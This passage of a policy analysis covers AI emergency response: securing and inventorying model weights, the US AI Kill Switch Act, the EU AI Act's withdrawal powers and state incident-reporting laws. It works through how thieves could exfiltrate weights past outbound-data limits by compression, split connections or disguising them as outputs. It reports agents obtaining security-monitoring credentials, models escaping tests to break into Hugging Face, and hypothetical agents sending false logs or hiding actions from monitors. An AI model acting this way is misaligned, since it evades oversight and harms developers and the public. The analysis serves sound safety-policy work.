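The difference matters because companies can be slow to notice an intruder. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had used several models without permission, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

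Nobody took any weights. If a similar route had led to the weights and stayed open for four weeks, a thief could have transferred about 24 terabytes at 10 megabytes a second, or about a quarter of a terabyte at 100 kilobytes a second.

A thief could cut the 116 days to 29 by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, or to less than 12 by finding ten connections with separate limits. Carrying the weights out on a hard drive would avoid the limit altogether.

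The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and severely disrupt legitimate work. Their usefulness may depend largely on what the machines do. A research cluster can probably work with a low limit, but a service that sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people needs to send about 7 megabytes a second, at six bytes a word. At that rate, a thief who could disguise weights as answers could get a terabyte out in 40 hours.

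The developer could divide its customers among 70 clusters and limit each cluster to 100 kilobytes a second, but a thief with access to several clusters could copy a different part of the file from each. Checking outputs might help more, and Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether they came from a particular set of weights. Stolen data disguised as an output would presumably fail this check, although Anthropic has described the prototype's purpose only as protecting the integrity of its models' outputs.

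The limit also applies to the developer. Moving a terabyte to a safer building would take 116 days, which is too long in an emergency, so the company has to secure the weights where they are or carry them out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves.

### Finding every copy

Everyday security protects the copies of the weights a company knows about, but an emergency plan also needs an inventory of every copy, including training checkpoints, backups, test copies and retired models. The inventory needs to record each copy's version and location, who can decrypt it and who can shut down the machine that holds it. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

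Copies of the weights at cloud companies are harder to track. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. But Habryka, a critic writing on LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as safe as its computing providers. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka pointed out that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights.

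Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky said instead that the policy didn't cover this threat. Since May 2025 it had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

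Habryka objected that people normally take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, and estimated the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic, but agreed to push for clearer wording.

Habryka's reading of "insider" is more natural, since people would not normally expect a company that promises to stop corporate spies to exempt its largest competitors. But the theft seems unlikely. Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

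In an emergency, a developer needs to know which of its partners' machines hold its weights, and whether it can make those copies unreadable without the partners' help. If it can't, its contracts should set a deadline for partners to make the copies unreadable and confirm that they have. Anthropic is building its own data centres, which will reduce its dependence on cloud companies but give it more buildings to guard. In October it added the physical security of these data centres to its goals.

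### Locking down

When staff suspect a theft, they should first stop anyone from creating, moving or deleting copies of the weights, since a thief may try to destroy evidence. They can then cancel access to the weights and change the encryption keys. A machine already running the model has usable weights in its memory, so it can keep running despite the new keys until engineers shut it down or restart it. If the machine serves customers, engineers need to give them a fallback, or at least a warning, first.

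Two-party control could slow the response to a theft. Requiring two people to open the weights makes sense, but one person should be able to lock them. Otherwise a security engineer who spots a theft at 3 a.m. has to find a colleague before stopping it. The emergency account also has to be out of reach of the company's own AI agents. At OpenAI, agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

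Engineers then seal the checkpoints they want to keep. They record a fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and store an encrypted copy offline. They can split the encryption key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. If three of the five work outside the company, its executives can't decrypt the copy on their own.

At SL5, RAND recommends keys that nobody can recover by another route. This removes a way in for thieves, but a company that loses its key can never decrypt the sealed weights. A company should practise opening a sealed checkpoint before it has to rely on one.

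To prove that no copies are missing, the team must check what it finds against its records. If the records show that staff made 40 copies of a model and destroyed 31, nine should remain, so a team that finds only eight has another to look for. A thief may have made a copy without leaving a record, but the limit on outbound data can help rule that out. At 100 kilobytes a second, at most 259 gigabytes can leave in 30 days. If the weights take up a terabyte and can't be compressed to that size, no complete copy can have left through that connection during the model's first month. An outside auditor could check this from the file size and the network hardware's settings, without seeing the weights.

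### Responding to a confirmed theft

A suspected theft and a confirmed one call for different answers to the seven questions. The table sets out one possible plan.

| Question | Suspected theft | Confirmed theft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | An alarm on fake weights, or unusual outbound traffic | Records of a complete transfer, or a copy found outside the company |
| Who decides? | The security engineer on duty | The chief executive or a named deputy, in contact with the government |
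| What stops? | Outbound data from the affected machines, and new access to the weights | The route the thief used, and every account connected with it |
| Who depends on it? | Researchers, and customers served by those machines | Everyone the thief might attack |
| What happens to the weights? | Nobody moves or deletes them | The company seals a copy and changes the keys to the rest |
| How does service resume? | After staff have accounted for every copy | On clean machines, possibly within hours |
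| Who checks? | Someone from outside the affected team | Independent investigators |

Withdrawing a stolen model from all users makes sense if the thief can still get into the developer's systems, or if the service helps the thief. Otherwise, withdrawal only takes the model away from other users, because the thief already has a copy. If the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, security teams need it even more after a theft, to find and fix vulnerabilities before the thief exploits them. The developer might do better to give trusted defenders more access.

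The developer should also warn governments and the companies most at risk. In its June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) classed the theft or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A thief who changes the weights may leave the company with a sabotaged model, so responders have to compare the running copies with the fingerprints of sealed copies before they resume service.

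### Keep the weights or destroy them?

Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it to delete weights that it couldn't adequately secure, but in November 2025 the company promised to keep the weights of every model it had released. Until it rewrote the policy in February 2026, the two promises would have conflicted if it had found that it couldn't secure a released model.

The best argument for keeping a model's weights is that the decision to shut it down may be wrong. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after eighteen days. If Anthropic had destroyed the weights on the first night, it would have had to pay to train the model again.

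Investigators also need the weights to test whether a model would repeat its behavior in a new situation, or whether a repair works, because logs only record what it did. After a theft, a developer could compare its own copy's answers with those of a service suspected of running the stolen model. Deletion may also face legal obstacles. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve weights, and creditors of an insolvent company would want to sell them.

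The longer a company keeps model weights, the greater the cumulative risk of theft. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 9.6%. A sealed copy in a vault should be safer than that, and is certainly safer than a copy that serves customers. Destroying the archived copy therefore hardly reduces the risk if the same model is still running in a dozen data centres.

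Destroying the weights has the advantage of being final, but only if the company finds every copy. OpenAI found one more checkpoint from its research model's family ten days after it began shutting down the hacking test. A developer that deletes a dangerous model also still has the data, code and people that produced it, so it can train another one. A competitor that hires its staff might do the same. In a later report, RAND notes that this kind of know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

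So in most emergencies there is a stronger case for keeping a sealed copy than for destroying them all, at least until the investigation ends. A sensible compromise is to destroy surplus copies as soon as staff have recorded them, and to keep two sealed copies in different places in case one fails. The company could set a date to decide whether it still needs them. If nobody has studied the weights for two years and the company has no plans to use them again, keeping them has little benefit.

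RAND's list of threats includes an armed break-in. If an attacker is about to seize a data centre, the company should destroy the weights there without stopping to investigate. Overwriting terabytes of data is slow, but deleting the only key takes seconds and makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. Staff also have to cut the power to machines that are running the model. These steps don't work if the attacker already has the key.

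### What nobody can take back

A developer cannot recall model weights once they are stolen or published. It can delete the original, win a lawsuit or persuade a website to remove the file, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using and copying it. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a publicly available model.

Releasing a safer version later doesn't solve the problem either, because people who want the dangerous version can keep it and retrain it. Anthropic expects that users could easily remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, and doubts that a model with public weights could pass Anthropic's tests for resistance to misuse.

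Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. The models performed worse than the best closed models, but their capabilities were often still concerning.

Some measures can still limit the harm after a model is stolen. Cloud companies can refuse to run it. Websites can remove download links, so casual users are less likely to find it. Software companies can fix the vulnerabilities the model is good at finding. These measures work best in the first days, before the thief has shared the weights or found enough computers to use them on a large scale. A developer that spends those days deciding whom to call will lose much of the chance to limit the harm.

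## The AI Kill Switch Act

When US officials wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, they had to use an export law. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced a bill designed for the purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies maintain a way to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and essential services.

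### Which companies and models it covers

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 50 million chip-hours, or about three weeks on 100,000 chips. The bill applies to companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through an API or similar service. A company is covered only if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

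Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that launched its first model in January and earned $3 billion by December wouldn't have to comply until the following year. The test may also leave out an established developer's newest model, because the $500 million has to come from "such technology", which could mean a single model or everything the company sells. If it means a single model, the law wouldn't cover a new one until at least the January after its release, and people know least about what a model can do in those first months.

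CISA could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. It would need to revisit the computing threshold too. If the price of renting a chip fell to $1 an hour, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the law applied.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is. The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police supports this, since Haiku is a small model. But a law that covered every model capable of filling in a web form would cover thousands of companies, and most of them couldn't do much damage.

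### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain four abilities:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't explain how stopping inference differs from shutting down. Stopping inference could still be the most useful item on the list, because a company that only ends users' access can leave its own agents running.

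In writing the rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated set of measures that the bill calls "deployment corrections", a term taken from O'Brien and colleagues. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or suspend it. The company might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

However, CISA only has to *consider* these measures. It could lawfully write rules that require the four basic abilities and nothing else, and then no company would have to prepare a fallback or any milder alternative to a shutdown.

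The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch. CISA would publish standards for shutting down a model, but they would be voluntary and due 90 days after the binding rules. Companies could therefore be building the switch before the standards are published.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

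- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the tools that monitor it or can shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, and getting access to its own weights without permission.

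None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where people deliberately look for a model's faults.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Only the second kind of incident requires actual harm, so a coding agent hiding a failed test from its monitoring software might qualify. CISA could receive a great many reports, most of them trivial.

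In other ways the definition is narrow. It covers a model obtaining its own weights, but not a person stealing them. The theft might lead to a covered incident later, if the stolen model caused ten deaths, but by then an order to the developer would come too late.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but doesn't need their agreement. Orderly liquidation of a financial company, by comparison, requires several separate approvals. A single decision-maker is faster, which could be essential if a model is attacking a power grid, but nobody else can stop a bad order before it takes effect. The bill's main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

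A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). It must tell operators and users about the order, as far as practicable, and explain how the order might affect them. The company then confirms to the Secretary that it has complied, and CISA must verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

This check is the best part of the bill. An inspector comparing OpenAI's records with its machines in July might have found the last checkpoint of its research model sooner. But the duty to preserve evidence begins only with an order, so a company that deleted its logs the day before wouldn't have broken that rule.

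The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. If the letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on 12 June had been an order under this bill, the deadlines would have been as follows.

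| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic asks the Secretary to reconsider | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 pm |
| The Secretary answers | Friday 19 June, if Anthropic asked on the Sunday |
| Anthropic asks the court for a review | Tuesday 11 August |

Under the bill, Anthropic would have had an answer more than a week before Fable came back, though from the same official who had issued the order. The bill doesn't appear to require a company to go to the Secretary first, so a company could go straight to court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

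A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an order. Fable was offline for about 18 days. Defying an order for that long would cost at most

18 × $20 million = $360 million

The fine is about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer could afford it. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives would probably take a judge's order more seriously than the fine.

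A grace period in the bill could weaken all of this. A failure caused by a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a minor fault found in a routine check. But if a software bug made the off switch fail during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix it.

### Testing the bill on June and July 2026

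Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable withdrawal and the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's text only partly supports this claim.

On the public evidence, no covered incident had occurred when the government acted against Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards, but this looks like the testing that the bill excludes. Fable hadn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had died. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If they could have proved this, the Secretary might have argued that Fable was pursuing a goal Anthropic never intended. But it is a stretch to call it loss of control when a model does what its user asks, and a court might well have rejected that argument.

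Some supporters seem to expect more from the bill than it contains. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, a credible risk would trigger only the graduated measures that CISA would consider requiring. The Secretary could use his own power only after an incident has occurred.

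The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter, so officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could use export-control law instead.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the break-in began in what OpenAI called an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills. The model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. CyberScoop criticizes the bill for leaving out the incidents that prompted it.

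The bill's drafters can't have had this incident in mind, though, because the version Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

The government could still reasonably argue that the bill applies. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But it leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was one test. Congress could settle this by adding that the exemption ends as soon as a model affects anyone outside the test. It could also state that the law covers a developer's unreleased models.

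Even then, an order would have come late, because OpenAI was already shutting the test down when it discovered the link to Hugging Face.

The bill fits the Medicare breach in Australia better, because the OpenAI agent involved was doing ordinary research. OpenAI had documented that breach by 12 August, so if the bill had covered the model, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government. But the report would have gone to the US government, and the bill doesn't require a company to warn the people its model has harmed.

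### Training runs and SB 1047

The four abilities that companies must maintain all concern a finished model. The bill gives the government no explicit power to halt a training run. Because an order "may include" the four actions, the Secretary could claim that it may also include others. The company could reply that the law had never required it to prepare for them.

Suppose CISA learns that a company's model has been hiding its actions from monitoring software. The Secretary orders a shutdown, the company complies, and inspectors confirm it. Meanwhile, the model's successor is still training on data produced by the model that was shut down.

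California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models, before they began training, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering training, the finished model and any versions of it under the developer's control. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, according to a Lawfare podcast.

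SB 1047 mostly let developers decide when to use the switch, whereas Lieu and Moran's federal bill would also let the government decide. A stronger law could combine SB 1047's coverage of training and yearly audits with the federal bill's orders and inspections.

Newsom has since changed course. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Later that month, he named a group of experts to help (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

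### Should the government have this power?

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that goes rogue. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models. Requiring that ability is the less controversial half of the bill, since people who support it may still disagree about who should be able to use it.

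The main argument for giving the government access to the switch is that companies have commercial reasons to delay a shutdown. Officials may also have intelligence about an attack that the company lacks. A government order could also help executives who want to shut a model down but fear that customers will sue, although the bill doesn't explicitly protect them from lawsuits.

The government also has some of this power already. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that, after the June order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States could treat frontier AI as a national-security asset but had no coherent rules for when to do so. This is a good argument for a statute. Anthropic's letter contained no details of the government's concern, whereas an order under the bill would require a finding that a defined incident had occurred and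 a report to Congress, and could be challenged in court.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill names that person, but the other two concerns are fair.

| Question | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
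| What triggers action? | One of four kinds of incident | Whether a test that escapes counts, and how minor an incident can be |
| Who decides? | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Who acts if the Secretary is out of reach |
| What stops? | Whatever the order specifies | Training runs and unreleased models |
| Who depends on it? | Users receive notice, and CISA considers backups and critical infrastructure | Whether anyone has to prepare a fallback |
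| What happens to the weights? | The company preserves them | How securely it must store them |
| How does service resume? | The company can ask for reconsideration or go to court | When an order expires, and what a company must prove to have it lifted |
| Who checks? | CISA, after the company confirms that it has complied | Whether the switch works before anyone needs it |

The lack of any rule for lifting an order could do the most damage. A government that disliked a company could keep its model offline by never accepting the repairs. Some commentators already suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Such abuse would be harder if orders expired automatically, perhaps after 14 days, unless an independent evaluator found that the danger remained.

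The reporting rule might also discourage honest reporting. A company that reports a minor incident gives the Secretary the legal basis for an order, so its lawyers will be tempted to decide that nothing reportable happened. Limiting orders to serious incidents while keeping the broad definition for reports would reduce that temptation.

CyberScoop mainly objects that a kill switch is a backdoor. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access to private messages, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is weak, as the article partly concedes, because the bill leaves the switch with companies that can already turn off the models they host. But a control that reaches every copy of a model at once would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to disrupt banks or power companies, so it would need to be as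 well protected as the weights.

The article also suggests that foreign governments would not want to run American agents under such a law. But foreign customers already had good reason to worry in June, when no such law existed. A public statute with limits might reassure them a little.

An order may also be impossible to carry out. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. They dismiss this as science fiction and a bad basis for policy, but it is less far-fetched than they suggest, given the access that OpenAI's agents gained to the company's own systems in July. If this did happen, a legal duty to maintain a switch wouldn't be enough, because the switch would also have to work from outside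 the systems that the model could reach.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. It describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that licenses a frontier developer's model, retrains it for hacking and runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending the company false logs. The company would probably earn too little to have any duties under the Lieu and Moran bill, and the frontier developer would have no control over the machines.

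The data centre's operator could switch off the servers, but the bill gives the Secretary no power over operators who only rent out space. Cutting the electricity might not work either. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could cut it quickly and legally, and that in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests that before giving an order, officials would need to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Without a new law, CISA could start preparing much of this in advance by keeping a directory of developers, cloud companies and data centres, with a contact at each who can be reached by phone at night.

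### The bill's chances

At the start of December 2026, the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, and told Bloomberg Government in November that this "can be done in a lame duck session".

The Senate has been reluctant to pass even a milder version. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require a kill switch in advanced models but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy said afterwards that there was "no appetite" among Republican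 senators to act, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Democratic senator Mark Warner said Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment", according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

Lieu's bill could also become part of a dispute over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

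If Congress doesn't pass the Kill Switch Act by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances in the House may be better then, because Democrats will control it and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking leader, Broadband Breakfast notes. Reintroducing the bill would also let them rewrite the testing exemption in light of the Hugging Face break-in.

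## Shutdown powers and reporting duties already in law

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2024 AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to have an AI model taken off the European market. California, New York and China also have rules for AI emergencies, but these are mostly about preparing for emergencies or reporting them.

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ and pass the threshold in

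10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a guide to complying with these duties, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

### How the Commission can remove a model

The Commission can take these steps:

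1. It asks the developer for documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of enforcement, and developers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt this.
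3. The AI Office may discuss safeguards with the developer. If the developer offers some, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses the request in the last step can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company that earned that much every quarter would have an annual turnover of $67.2 billion and could be fined up to about $2 billion. Under the American bill, defying an order for 18 days would cost at most $360 million.

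Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping its supply, while recalling it means taking it away from customers who already have it. The difference hardly matters for a model behind an API, since the developer can end everyone's access, but it matters more when a partner holds a copy of the weights.

Article 93 sets a higher bar for requiring safeguards than for withdrawing a model. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The lower bar could save time in an emergency, but a developer would probably argue in court that the Commission should have tried a milder measure first.

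The Commission set out the details in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators can demand the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Where confidentiality requires it, they can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, but a security team may need the same logs to notice someone copying the weights. A limit on outbound data would still work without those logs, so a developer would be wise to set one before the evaluators arrive.

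In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer followed every rule and still released a model that turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could not meet the second condition and would have to rely on Article 93.

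The timetable suits ordinary regulation better than emergencies. Time limits start on the next working day, so a deadline set on a Friday evening doesn't begin to run until Monday. All three of OpenAI's security alerts in June and July 2026 came at weekends. Like the American bill, the regulation also lacks an expiry date for interim measures.

The Commission may also be short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

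### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission (2025) published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed (Soares, 2026).

Parts of the Code come close to a shutdown plan. When a signatory releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would change that conclusion. Those conditions could serve as triggers, but if one occurs, the signatory has to update the report and reassess the risk within "a reasonable amount of time". It has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model only if it finds the risk unacceptable and milder measures would not be enough. In a fast emergency, the signatory would need to act long before it finished updating the report.

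Signatories also have to decide who is responsible for what. A large company can comply by putting an executive who runs research or products in charge of managing risks and responding to serious incidents, and having a second executive from outside those businesses monitor the work. This is a sensible check in normal times, but in an emergency the executive in charge could be the one with the most to lose from stopping the model. The Code's measures on responsibility don't require a deputy or give the night staff authority to act.

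Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report, after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

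The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the developer's response.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But it filed no formal report when its models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission knew about the May incident and was in contact with the company.

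It isn't clear that the Act required a report in either case. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Hugging Face break-in killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious damage to property. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer unsure whether an incident qualifies has little reason to spend the first days of an emergency debating it.

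Each signatory decides which attackers it intends to keep away from its model weights and explains to the AI Office how its protections will do so. The Code mentions RAND's study as a possible guide. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that the measures include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. One measure is a register of every stored copy of those weights, which responders would need after a theft. The protections have to last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so withdrawing a model doesn't end the duty to guard its weights.

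### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Office began looking into the summer's break-ins soon after it gained its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

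Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over the break-ins. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed to apply when a product goes on sale, and that experts haven't agreed how it applies to models still in testing.

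The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The facts of the Hugging Face case help the Commission a little. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so it is hard to describe all of the work as testing before release. But the unreleased prototype did most of the damage. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could reply that it never meant the test to reach the real world. Both companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for the break-ins, which happened before it gained the power to issue fines on 2 August.

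Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest measures would do little about an internal model. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's availability on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic did this voluntarily for its internal evaluations in October.

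### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027.

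All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
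- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

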